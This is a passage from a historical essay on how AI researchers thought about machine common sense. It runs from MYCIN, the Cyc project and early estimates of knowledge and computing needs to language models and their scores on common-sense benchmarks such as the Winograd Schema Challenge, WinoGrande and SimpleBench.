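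McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as the user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. Experts he consulted disagreed about whether it would be right to sell it to doctors on cassettes. Some thought this would be fine if somebody kept the program up to date, while others thought it was nowhere near usable because it did not detect when it had reached its limits.

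The audience took up the same question in the discussion after the lecture, printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*. One member proposed that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three (program, physician and patient) have common sense. McCarthy answered that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed it too. Another member asked whether a program would need 20 years of experience to develop a decent amount of common sense. McCarthy gave no date, but said that if anyone in 1963 had known how to make a program learn what a person learns in 20 years, "it might be pretty smart by now".

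He had set out his general position the year before in a draft, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983). He held that many impressive and useful programs need little common sense, but general intelligence requires it. Until programs have some, a person has to use their own to decide whether a program suits the situation. This describes the successful expert systems well, since they relied on the common sense of the people who wrote the rules and the people who read the advice.

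### Would enough expert systems add up?

Some people hoped, with some reason, that programs would stop being brittle as they acquired more knowledge. Goldstein and Papert held that intelligence rests on the ability to use large amounts of diverse knowledge, not on a few general principles. They quoted Minsky and Papert's suggestion that a very intelligent person's thinking might differ little from a child's, except in what that person knows about organising knowledge. If so, a program that knew enough about enough subjects might become generally intelligent, and each new expert system would be a step towards such a program.

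The experience of MYCIN's builders counts against the last part of this claim. They removed the medical rules from MYCIN and used what was left, which they called EMYCIN, to build programs for other fields of medicine and for engineering. The same inference procedure worked in all of them, but each field needed its own rules, so having a program about lungs did not make it easier to write one about bridges.

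Part of the trouble was that a rule like MYCIN's ties a fact to one use. McCarthy gave the example that two objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or predict that an intruder who steps on the gravel will alert the dog. With rules like MYCIN's, a programmer would have to write the fact separately for each use.

MYCIN's rules also left out the reasons behind them. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists several kinds of connection that the program treated alike. For example, streptomycin can cause deafness, all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods by definition, and a particular hospital has seen proportionally more *E. coli* infections in left-handed people, probably by chance. A physician knows which of these to rely on when a case is unusual. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, MYCIN's rules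 rest on models of disease that the program does not contain, and stating that knowledge explicitly would make such a system easier to understand and change.

But even better rules from specialists would have left out most of common sense, because specialists were not asked about it. Goldstein and Papert compared "John tickled the girl with the feather" with "John tickled the girl with the funny nose". A five-year-old realises that John probably used the feather and that the nose belongs to the girl, since feathers are good for tickling and noses are not. No physician or engineer would think of putting this in a rule, so building expert systems for more specialities would not have supplied such knowledge. Cyc, a project to write down everyday facts directly, was one response.

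Goldstein and Papert's broader claim has held up much better, since it is hard to imagine language models being so general without such diverse knowledge. But the models got that knowledge from ordinary text, which mentions feathers and noses as well as bacteria, rather than from specialists' pooled rules. The idea that general ability could be assembled from narrow programs failed.

### The panel on the "AI winter"

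In 1984, with companies rushing to build expert systems, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether the boom would end badly. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large US military programme, would collapse, Japan's Fifth Generation project and every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

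Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large firms were setting up AI groups staffed partly by people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected their executives to complain to the government when the groups produced little. He also feared that the money was drawing people away from the hard problems. He withdrew his own forecast more plainly than most forecasters of the period did. Ten years earlier, when a colleague told him he was promising too much, he had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and added that he might not manage it in fifty.

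B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticised the belief that more of the same, such as running 30,000 rules, would be enough. He expected an "AI dusk" rather than an AI winter, and thought it might do the field good.

John McDermott, who had built R1, disagreed with the premise of the panel. He argued that customers who got something useful would be content, even if they had hoped for more. An audience member asked for successful expert systems from the previous five years, other than R1, and said he could not see any. McDermott named several, including some at Digital, but admitted that he did not know how much money the ones built elsewhere were saving. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few more years.

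His list was right, but he misjudged the customers. Senator notes that a conference founded in 1989 accepted only applications already in use, and it had 30 papers in its first year. But by then spending on AI was already falling. The Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by the Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. So the milder version of Drew McDermott's scenario happened within his five years, although he had thought it unlikely.

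Lack of common sense was only one of the causes. Senator also lists brittleness, the inability to learn and the cost of keeping thousands of rules up to date. Some causes had little to do with intelligence. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook the specialised machines. Customers also wanted programs that already contained knowledge of their industry, while many AI companies were selling tools like EMYCIN, which had no such knowledge built in.

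Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project outlasted the American boom and produced experimental machines that ran many logical inferences at once, but it did not reach its main goals, which quietly disappeared in the 1990s. The more useful parts of expert systems survived under other names. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, and companies went on using it without thinking of it as AI.

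## How much knowledge and computing power was common sense thought to need?

MYCIN used fewer than 500 rules to prescribe antibiotics about as well as a specialist. Nobody knew how many rules or facts a machine would need for common sense, but from 1950 onwards several people tried to estimate the number, or the storage, labour and computing speed that a thinking machine would require. Their estimates are easier to check than a forecast that gives only a date, because anyone can redo the arithmetic and see which steps were guesses.

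### Turing's billion digits

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked what a machine would need in order to do well at his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator may ask about anything, and so would soon identify a machine that lacked common sense.

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10 billion to a million billion bits. He preferred the lower figures, and he believed that people use only a very small fraction of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it for storing visual impressions. He therefore wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game required more than a billion bits, at least against a blind opponent. That is 125 megabytes, or half the size he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

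Turing thought that computers probably did not need to be any faster, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is 3,000 person-years of labour, or about 1.1 billion digits if they worked every day of the year.

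Turing wanted a quicker method. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, in the hope that a child's brain has rather little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". He thought the teacher would need some kind of language as well as rewards and punishments, which carry very little information. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine.

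The storage figure depends almost entirely on the "very small fraction", for which Turing gave no evidence. His argument about speed is weaker still because it compares one part of a computer with one nerve cell. A part a thousand times faster than a cell can at best do the work of a thousand cells, and the brain has billions, many of them active at once. Claude Shannon made this point about the brain in 1961.

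### Counting what people know

Marvin Minsky measured knowledge in facts rather than bits. In his 1968 introduction to *Semantic Information Processing*, a collection of early AI research, he estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. He thought a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told unconvinced readers to multiply the figures by ten.

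In *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, Minsky (2000) supposed that a thousand of our most common words each have links to thousands of other concepts, which makes millions of units of knowledge for language alone. He thought that vision, hearing, touch, handling objects and dealing with people must each need a structure of similar size. In *Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, he estimated a total of a few dozen million items. He allowed perhaps a million for each important realm of life, and found it easy to think of a dozen such realms but hard to think of a hundred.

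Some of the figures behind this total look too small to support it. For the social realm, Minsky estimated thousands of facts about each of tens of people, hundreds about each of some hundreds of others, and tens about each of up to a thousand more. Each group comes to some tens of thousands of facts, so the three together fall well short of a million. But he wanted only a rough order of magnitude, and one smaller realm would not change the total much.

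Minsky also estimated an upper limit from how fast people learn. He wrote that no repeatable experiment had shown anyone retaining more than about one bit for every two seconds of prolonged learning. At that rate, someone who learned for sixteen hours a day would store about 1.3 megabytes a year, or some 26 megabytes by the age of twenty, even less than Turing's 125 megabytes. Minsky rounded the rate up to a few bits per second, so his own figure was "a few megabytes per year". However, the experiments tested what people could later reproduce, and much of common sense, such as how hard to grip an egg, is not something people can recite.

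Douglas Lenat, who tried to write common sense down in a project called Cyc, needed a count for practical reasons. He and his colleagues collected several estimates of how many concepts a finished system would contain, and most came out near a million:

- The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each, which gives 900,000.
- Minsky multiplied 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 by four new concepts an hour, which gives 800,000.
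- Another estimate started from a trillion brain cells and gave each cell the job of linking two concepts. A million concepts make a trillion such pairs.
- A Japanese dictionary project found that an educated speaker knows about 200,000 words.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. A 21-year-old has lived only about 184,000 hours, including sleep, so cannot have been awake for 200,000. With sixteen waking hours a day, Minsky's method gives about 490,000 concepts. The rate of four concepts an hour was also a guess, as was the idea that each brain cell links one pair. When several guesses can each be off by a factor of ten, people can easily choose values that agree.

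Counting facts was also a problem because, as Bar-Hillel had pointed out, people can infer an endless number of facts from the ones they know. So a count makes sense only for the facts a machine stores, and the number it must store depends on how much it can infer.

### More speed or better ideas?

Hans Moravec, then a graduate student working on robots at Stanford, thought machines mainly lacked raw computing power. Between 1975 and 1977 he compared computers with the brain and found the computers millions of times too weak. He likened computing power to engine power in an aircraft, which needs a certain minimum to fly at all but can fly even with a crude design if it has far more than that.

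A forecaster can easily turn an argument like this into a date. A millionfold shortfall in computing power is about twenty doublings. If the power researchers can afford doubles every year, they will close the gap in twenty years, and if it doubles every two years, in forty. The date therefore depends on the size of the shortfall, the speed of the doubling, and the assumption that someone will know how to use the machine once it is available.

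John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory where Moravec worked, did not share that assumption. He wrote in 1974 that AI research had not reached the point where faster computation alone would allow large advances. His account of computer chess shows why. A program can often skip a line of play because it has already found a better one, and the rule for doing this systematically is called the alpha-beta heuristic. McCarthy estimated that a program without it might examine a million positions to reach a result it could have reached with a thousand, so adding the heuristic could help as much as making the computer a thousand times faster. The earliest chess programmers missed it, although people clearly use it when they play.

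McCarthy did think that once someone had written a program as intelligent as a person, they could make it much more intelligent just by running it on a faster machine with more memory. In 1974, the main memory he described as common in AI research held only 262,144 words of 36 bits, or about 9.4 million bits. In 1950, Turing had called ten million bits practicable and thought the imitation game might take a hundred times as many.

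Faster and larger machines also cost money, and in 1965 I. J. Good tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. This was a reason to spend almost any sum on a machine that was sure to work, but it did not help anyone judge whether a given machine would.

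### Why Lenat decided to write it all down

Cyc was the most direct test of the idea that common sense is mainly a matter of having enough facts. Lenat came to it after writing programs meant to make discoveries. One of them, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It found the prime numbers, among other things, but eventually stopped producing anything interesting. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw on a vast store of everyday knowledge, and that somebody would have to give computers the same knowledge.

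He left his post at Stanford and began the project in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, described the result as an expert system whose subject was all everyday objects and actions. It contained assertions to this effect:

- People eat only while they are awake.
- Other people's noses are usually visible, but their hearts are not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

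Lenat argued that a program could not understand ordinary text without common-sense facts, even though nobody puts them in an encyclopedia and telling them to another adult would be confusing or insulting. For example, suppose a sentence says that Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator has to know that the kettle heats the water. Lenat thought that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such questions.

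He thought a program could not learn common sense by reading until it already had some, because it needed common sense to understand what it read. He therefore planned to write about a million assertions by hand so that the program would understand enough to collect the rest itself. He called this priming the pump. He later wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had known they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

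### From a wet horse to a smiling parent

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explained that the staff chose what to write by looking through ordinary texts for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its head" means the horse's head, and that "its roof" in the same sentence would mean the barn's roof.

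An employee would write down that horses have heads and then try to generalise the assertion, in this case to animals. Other assertions followed: an animal has only one head, keeps it for life, and does not share it with another animal. Each was true only by default, to allow for two-headed calves and the monsters of Greek myth. The employee also had to place each assertion in a context. For example, people can see each other's noses in an ordinary room, but not in total darkness.

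In logical form, "People love their children" becomes:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This means that every person x who is a parent of y loves y. Lenat and Marcus showed how Cyc could use it to answer a question about a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Someone states the situation in logic. There is a person, a daughter and an event in which the daughter walks. The person sees the event, and there is no earlier event in which the daughter walked.
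2. The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that the person is not smiling.
3. It combines "A daughter is one of a person's children" with the rule above, and deduces that this person loves this daughter.
4. Two more assertions are that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that anyone who sees an event knows who did what. So the person knows that the daughter has accomplished something.
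5. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, and when something makes them happy they smile. So the person is smiling.
6. This contradicts the assumption in step 2, so the program drops the assumption and answers yes.

The chain of steps also serves as an explanation if a user asks why. It is a strong argument but not a proof, because some parents do not love their children and some happy people do not smile.

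This is very close to what McCarthy proposed in 1958 for the trip to the airport, but McCarthy needed sixteen premises, while Cyc had to find the right half-dozen among millions. A general method of deduction was far too slow, so the staff wrote special-purpose reasoners for common kinds of problem and stored some knowledge in several forms to suit different reasoners. For instance, one reasoner keeps a list of everything that each place lies within, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through city, state, country and planet. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

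The general method remained as a last resort until Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. His team quietly switched it off in about 2010, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The combinatorial explosion therefore remained, and Cyc could answer queries only where somebody had written a shortcut to avoid it.

The staff also gave up numerical certainty factors like MYCIN's. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, someone would always be adjusting the fourth decimal place to make one rule override another. Instead, they recorded that one assertion was less likely than another, and had the program weigh arguments for and against each conclusion.

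### Lenat's forecasts

In *Cyc*, a critical history from 2025, Yuxi Liu reconstructed the project's record from papers, talks and news reports, and found that Lenat repeatedly expected the program to begin learning for itself within about ten years.

| Year | Forecast or estimate |
|---|---|
| 1985 | The staff would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work |
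| 1986 | Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that |
| 1991 | At about 10 million facts, in 1994 or 1995, Cyc would learn more readily by reading than from its staff |
| 1995 | Hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years were "very high" |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person, and all of humanity's knowledge by 2011 |

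The first estimate of the work needed to build Cyc was 30,000 working days, or between 120 and 150 person-years. It was based on encoding an encyclopedia in which most articles had one paragraph, at about a day per paragraph. The calculation was reasonable, but Lenat's team soon realised that Cyc needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. There was no list of that knowledge, so the team couldn't estimate the work in the same way.

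In *CYC-O*, a WIRED interview from before 1997, the interviewer asked Lenat why the number of rules thought necessary had risen from one million to two million and then to four million. Lenat answered that "we drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are", and said that another 20 to 40 million things remained to be added over the next decade.

Lenat's forecast of the labour was good. By 2017 his team had put in about 2,000 person-years, which was the upper figure in his 1986 forecast and two-thirds of Turing's estimate for writing a thinking machine's program by hand. The number of assertions passed every early target, reaching about 24 million by 2017 and, by Liu's count, about 30 million in the end. The assertions were meant to enable the program to learn for itself by reading, but it never began to do so.

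### What $200 million bought

Liu put the total cost at about $200 million, which is $100,000 for each of the 2,000 person-years and a little under $7 for each of the 30 million assertions. Liu estimated that assertions cost about $5 each up to 2010 and about 70 cents each after 2015. The drop might mean that existing knowledge had begun to make new knowledge easier to add, as Lenat had hoped. Liu thought it might also mean that the newer assertions were simpler, because many of them restated business rules that customers already had in writing.

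Cyc could do some things that earlier expert systems could not. Lenat described working prototypes that used common sense to find errors in databases, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. If someone typed that it felt good to rest bare toes on the warm wooden "sock", Cyc could identify "dock" as the likely word. Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc could almost instantly give the number of thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, though nobody had entered the answer.

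Cyc's mistakes showed how much people leave unsaid. It once deduced that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted, because melted bronze is still bronze and nobody had stated that a statue has to keep its shape. At another point it concluded that everyone in the world was Lenat's friend, because everyone it had information about was.

Liu found only two applications with a detailed public description. One was a database on terrorism with more than 200,000 assertions. The other, at the Cleveland Clinic, let doctors search for patients who might suit a study. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gave an example search, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation that drains fluid from around the heart).

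The clinic's system is some of the best evidence for Lenat's approach. He said in 2019 that it had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in its knowledge base. If so, general knowledge carried over from one field to another, unlike MYCIN's rules. But the figure comes from Lenat, and it measures how often Cyc used the old assertions, not how much worse the answers would have been without them.

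Lenat told MIT Technology Review that Cyc was being sold more widely in 2016 partly because of its "doneness", and that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance or oncology. By his earlier standard it was far from done, since it had less than a third of the 100 million assertions he had once expected a typical person to have.

### The case for Cyc

Lenat and Marcus published their defence in July 2023, shortly before Lenat died. They argued that language models produce plausible text without any guarantee that it is correct. ChatGPT had given one doctor a reference to a nonexistent journal article. It had also given them contradictory answers about *Romeo and Juliet*, first that Romeo kills himself and, just afterwards, that there was no way to know whether he dies. Cyc, by contrast, could list every step of an argument and the origin of every fact in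 it. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models so that each could check the other's conclusions.

Some of this still holds. Language models in 2026 make far fewer blunders like the one about Romeo, but they still give confident wrong answers, and it is hard to trace an answer back to its source. An explicit chain of reasoning is an advantage where a mistake would be serious. But logic in general has this advantage, so it doesn't help to establish how much common sense Cyc had, or whether writing facts by hand was a good way to get it.

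Outsiders could not easily judge how well Cyc worked. Liu reports that it never took part in public benchmarks, and quotes a 2015 complaint by Marcus and Ernest Davis that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. The company released part of the knowledge base in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the aim, calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system was closed.

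Stephen Wolfram, who also builds software for computing with facts about the world, agreed with Lenat about the goal. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he wrote that an AI must somehow have lots of knowledge of the world built in, but he treated how to encode and use it as the open question. Cyc's record supports separating the two issues. It is strong evidence that tens of millions of hand-written assertions, with the reasoning methods Lenat's team had, were not enough for a program to start learning by reading. It cannot establish whether Cyc had too few assertions, the wrong kind, or too little ability to use them, so a defender could always argue that it needed another ten million.

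### Fifteen trillion pieces of text

Language models learned to read without any such list. Their builders start with a network that contains no facts and train it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it reported training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

In 2000, Minsky considered gathering knowledge from the web but saw a serious obstacle. Much of common sense, he wrote, "has never been recorded at all" because it seemed too obvious to describe. Lenat wrote assertions by hand for the same reason. They were right that few people state such facts, but the facts still affect what people write. Hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, but many stories describe people waking up and then having breakfast, and very few describe these events in the opposite order. A network that predicts text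 well has to reflect this pattern.

Minsky's million facts would take up far less space than this training text. If each fact takes 100 bytes, enough for a sentence of about a hundred letters, a million facts take 100 megabytes, a little less than Turing's estimate. At the same size per assertion, Cyc's 30 million assertions would take 3 gigabytes. Kimi K2's training text, at about four bytes a token, comes to 62 terabytes, which is about 620,000 times the size of Minsky's facts and about 20,000 times the size of Cyc's assertions.

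The 620,000-fold difference does not show that Minsky underestimated common sense by that much, because he estimated what a machine has to store, while the training text is what a network has to read. Most of that text is repetition, and much of it covers other things, including computer programs, specialist knowledge and many languages. The trained model is a fairer comparison because it is what the network keeps after reading. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which is still 10,000 times Minsky's figure, but they also hold everything else the model learned.

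Networks need this much text partly because they learn inefficiently. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 130,000 years to read Kimi K2's training text. Children acquire common sense in a few years from much less language, though they also learn by seeing and handling things. A better training method might teach the same facts with far less text.

The number of facts a program needs also depends on how they are written. Lenat and Marcus gave the example of telling apart the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, which would take about a hundred million rules like "No moose is a mouse". Cyc's staff replaced these with the biologists' classification and a single rule, that two groups do not overlap unless one is part of the other, and the program could still answer the same questions. Lenat therefore called the exact number of assertions a red herring,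 although he kept using it in his forecasts. Minsky's figure of a million facts also left out the method a program would need to find and apply the right one. A language model's parameters both store facts and apply them, so nobody can divide them into those for facts and those for reasoning.

### What the computing took

Computing power is easier to compare, because operations differ less from machine to machine. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters to process each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter used, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in all. The computers that McCarthy described in 1974 could read or write a word of memory in a millionth of a second, so they could do at most about a million operations a second. One of them would have needed around 95 billion years to train the model.

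Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 64 billion in total. McCarthy's computer would have needed about eighteen hours to produce one token, if its memory could have held the model. It would have had to be 640,000 times faster to produce ten tokens a second, which is about twice the pace of fast speech.

Moravec's estimate that computers were millions of times too weak was therefore roughly right for running a model of this kind, but far too low for training one. Training it in two months would take a machine about 600 billion times as fast as McCarthy's. Turing was wrong, at least for this method, to think that the machines of 1950 were fast enough, since a computer doing a thousand operations a second would take two years to produce a single token.

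In the 1980s, Danny Hillis built the Connection Machine, a computer with a very large number of simple processors, partly so that he could simulate more nerve cells. In an interview for Web of Stories, he estimated that he had increased the number by a factor of perhaps 10,000 but was still short by another factor of a thousand or a million. He said that once people had big enough machines and enough data, neural networks worked "pretty much with exactly the algorithms that people imagined in the 1950s and 1960s".

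Hillis was too generous to the early researchers in suggesting that they had the main ideas and lacked only the hardware. If he were right, Moravec's position would be stronger than McCarthy's. But most of the early networks had very few layers. Researchers had no practical way to train networks with many layers until the 1980s, and no design that let a network relate every word in a long passage to every other until 2017. McCarthy was also right about the programs of his own time. Faster machines would have let them search further, but somebody would still have had to write down what they searched through.

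## When did machines match people on written tests of common sense?

Nobody had to list everyday facts for language models, so researchers had to test afterwards, mostly with written questions, how much common sense the models had picked up. The best-known kind of question goes back to Terry Winograd, whose program for discussing coloured blocks had impressed Lighthill. In 1973 Michie quoted a pair of Winograd's sentences in which city councilmen refuse to give some women a permit for a demonstration. One sentence ends "because they feared violence", and "they" means the councilmen. The other ends "because they advocated revolution", and "they" means the women.

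The two sentences have the same grammar, so readers must rely on what they know about councils and protesters. Michie wrote that readers interpret them by drawing on connected knowledge from "almost every corner" of society and politics. If he was right, a program that reliably understood such sentences would need a large part of common sense.

### Levesque's test

Nearly forty years later, Hector Levesque, who went on to co-write *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, built a test on this idea and called it the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the test's history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped create the test.

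A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences differing in a word or phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The trophy is too large, but if "small" replaces "large", the suitcase is too small. Levesque added rules to block shortcuts:

- The meaning of a single word must not give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" breaks this rule, because pills cannot be pregnant.
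- Words that often occur together must not give it away either. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" breaks this one, because "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear in the same texts.
- Both sentences must sound natural. Ideally a reader would not even notice that the pronoun was ambiguous.

The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the noun nearest to the pronoun would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it would score about 50%, the same as guessing. So would a program that relied on any other clue that doesn't depend on the word that changes between the two sentences. Levesque thought this made his test harder to cheat than Turing's imitation game, and it was also easier to mark.

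Davis wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. Many promising ideas failed. He tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes", followed by a remark that some of "them" were foolish or worthless, but people speak of foolish mistakes far more often than of foolish books. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and most researchers report scores on the first 273. The sentences cover a good range of everyday matters, such as which of two stacked sacks someone has to move first, and how people feel when nobody thanks them for paying for a college education.

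Some researchers doubted from the start that the test would measure what Levesque wanted. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for this narrow problem "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, a language-processing researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test.

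### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran as a contest only once, in 2016. The organisers began with 60 pronoun questions taken from books and other published texts, because these were easier to collect than schemas. Six programs entered, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on knowledge that their programmers had coded by hand to fit the published examples, so they did no better than chance on new questions.

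Programs that reasoned with explicit facts had the same trouble as Cyc. One solved 84% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into its notation and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when another program did the translating.

Language models did not need this preparation. Researchers can test a model by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and seeing which version the model gives a higher probability. At first this worked only moderately well, but scores rose quickly in 2019.

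| Year | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 (May) | BERT, a Google language model, with further training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| 2019 (November) | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with further training on 40,000 similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, with no further training | 88.3% |

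Vid Kocijan, who led the work behind the May 2019 score, was a graduate student at the time, as Hovy had predicted.

Levesque's group had assumed that people would score close to 100%. But people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas in one study and 86.5% on the whole set in another, though Kocijan and colleagues call the second figure anomalously low. So by November 2019, the best system was about level with ordinary people on this test.

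### Clues, leaks and bad questions

The creators of the challenge concluded that it had been easy for people and easy to mark, as they intended, but had not been an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to work out what a pronoun referred to. They now called this a mistake, because a machine may solve a problem quite differently.

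In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 questions, or 13.6%, contained clues that made them solvable by simple word association. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs, not trees, so a program can choose the roof just because "roof" and "repaired" often appear together. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed on the rest would score only about 57%, so these clues explain little of the 90%.

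Another worry was that the models' training data might have contained the answers. The schemas were on the web, which was also the source of most of the training text. Some of the question sets used for extra training also contained near-copies of the test sentences. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues corrected for leaks, leftover clues and lenient marking, and the scores of existing models fell significantly. Their analysis covered models with extra training on this type of question, so it does not explain how GPT-3 scored 88% without any.

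Leaks cannot explain everything either. The test questions in a related benchmark came from unpublished schemas, and in June 2019 a model got 89% of them right, compared with 96% for people. By then models could evidently handle pronoun sentences they had never seen, including many without an obvious clue.

The objection that pronouns are a small part of common sense is harder to answer. A model that could tell whether "it" referred to a trophy or a suitcase might still fail to use the same fact about size when planning how to load a van. Models of that time often could not pick the right explanation for a correct answer, and in 2020 GPT-3 failed on an example from a 1972 dissertation. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence that such systems reasoned consistently well about everyday matters. That was a fair description of the models they knew, but it concerned tasks other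 than resolving pronouns, and models have since improved greatly on those tasks.

### More questions, worse questions

WinoGrande, the source of RoBERTa's 40,000 practice questions, was the Allen Institute for AI's attempt to build a harder test of the same kind. The institute paid people online to write roughly 44,000 sentences, using random topics from how-to articles to vary them. Other workers checked the sentences.

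A program then removed questions that seemed to contain clues. It used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If more than 75% of the classifiers got a question right, it could probably be answered from a pattern in the wording, so it became a candidate for removal. After repeated rounds, 12,282 questions remained.

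The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions were missing their other half, and so lacked the protection that Levesque had designed the pairs to provide. Some questions also still contained clues. One describes Justin as bipolar and Robert as anxious, and asks which of them "had terrible nerves recently". A web search is enough to connect nerves with anxiety.

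Other questions were badly written. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, were square, which gives the answer away. In another, George wanted both men in a duel to use knives because the knife, or the gun, could "partially injure them", and it is hard to tell what the writer meant.

People scored 94% on WinoGrande. RoBERTa scored 79% in the first published results, and a model called UNICORN reached 91% in 2021. Kocijan and colleagues treated UNICORN's score as human-level performance, although it was about three points lower. That gap is hard to interpret because the test includes questions like the one about the duel. A person who answers sensibly will sometimes disagree with the answer key, while a model trained on thousands of similar questions can learn what the question writers tended to mean.

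Davis's list of common-sense benchmarks had 157 entries by the time he and his colleagues finished their history, but they doubted that any collection of small questions of a single type could be an adequate test. They suggested tasks that are harder to mark, such as answering open questions about a long document or following spoken instructions for a new job.

### Questions that fool one person in six

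SimpleBench, which appeared in 2024, kept the multiple-choice format but aimed its questions at the weaknesses of language models. It includes questions about space and time, questions about social situations, and trick questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in its description, *SimpleBench*, that the test has 213 questions with six options each and that a model's score is its average over five attempts.

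One sample question in SimpleBench's *Simple Bench Public* tests whether the reader notices that ice melts quickly in a hot frying pan. Beth puts four ice cubes in the pan in the first minute, five in the second and some more in the third, and the question gives an average, as a school arithmetic problem would.

The scores rose from little better than guessing, which would give 16.7%, to slightly above the human average in two years.

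| Model | Released | SimpleBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 81.9% |
| *People* | | *83.7%* |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 86.6% |

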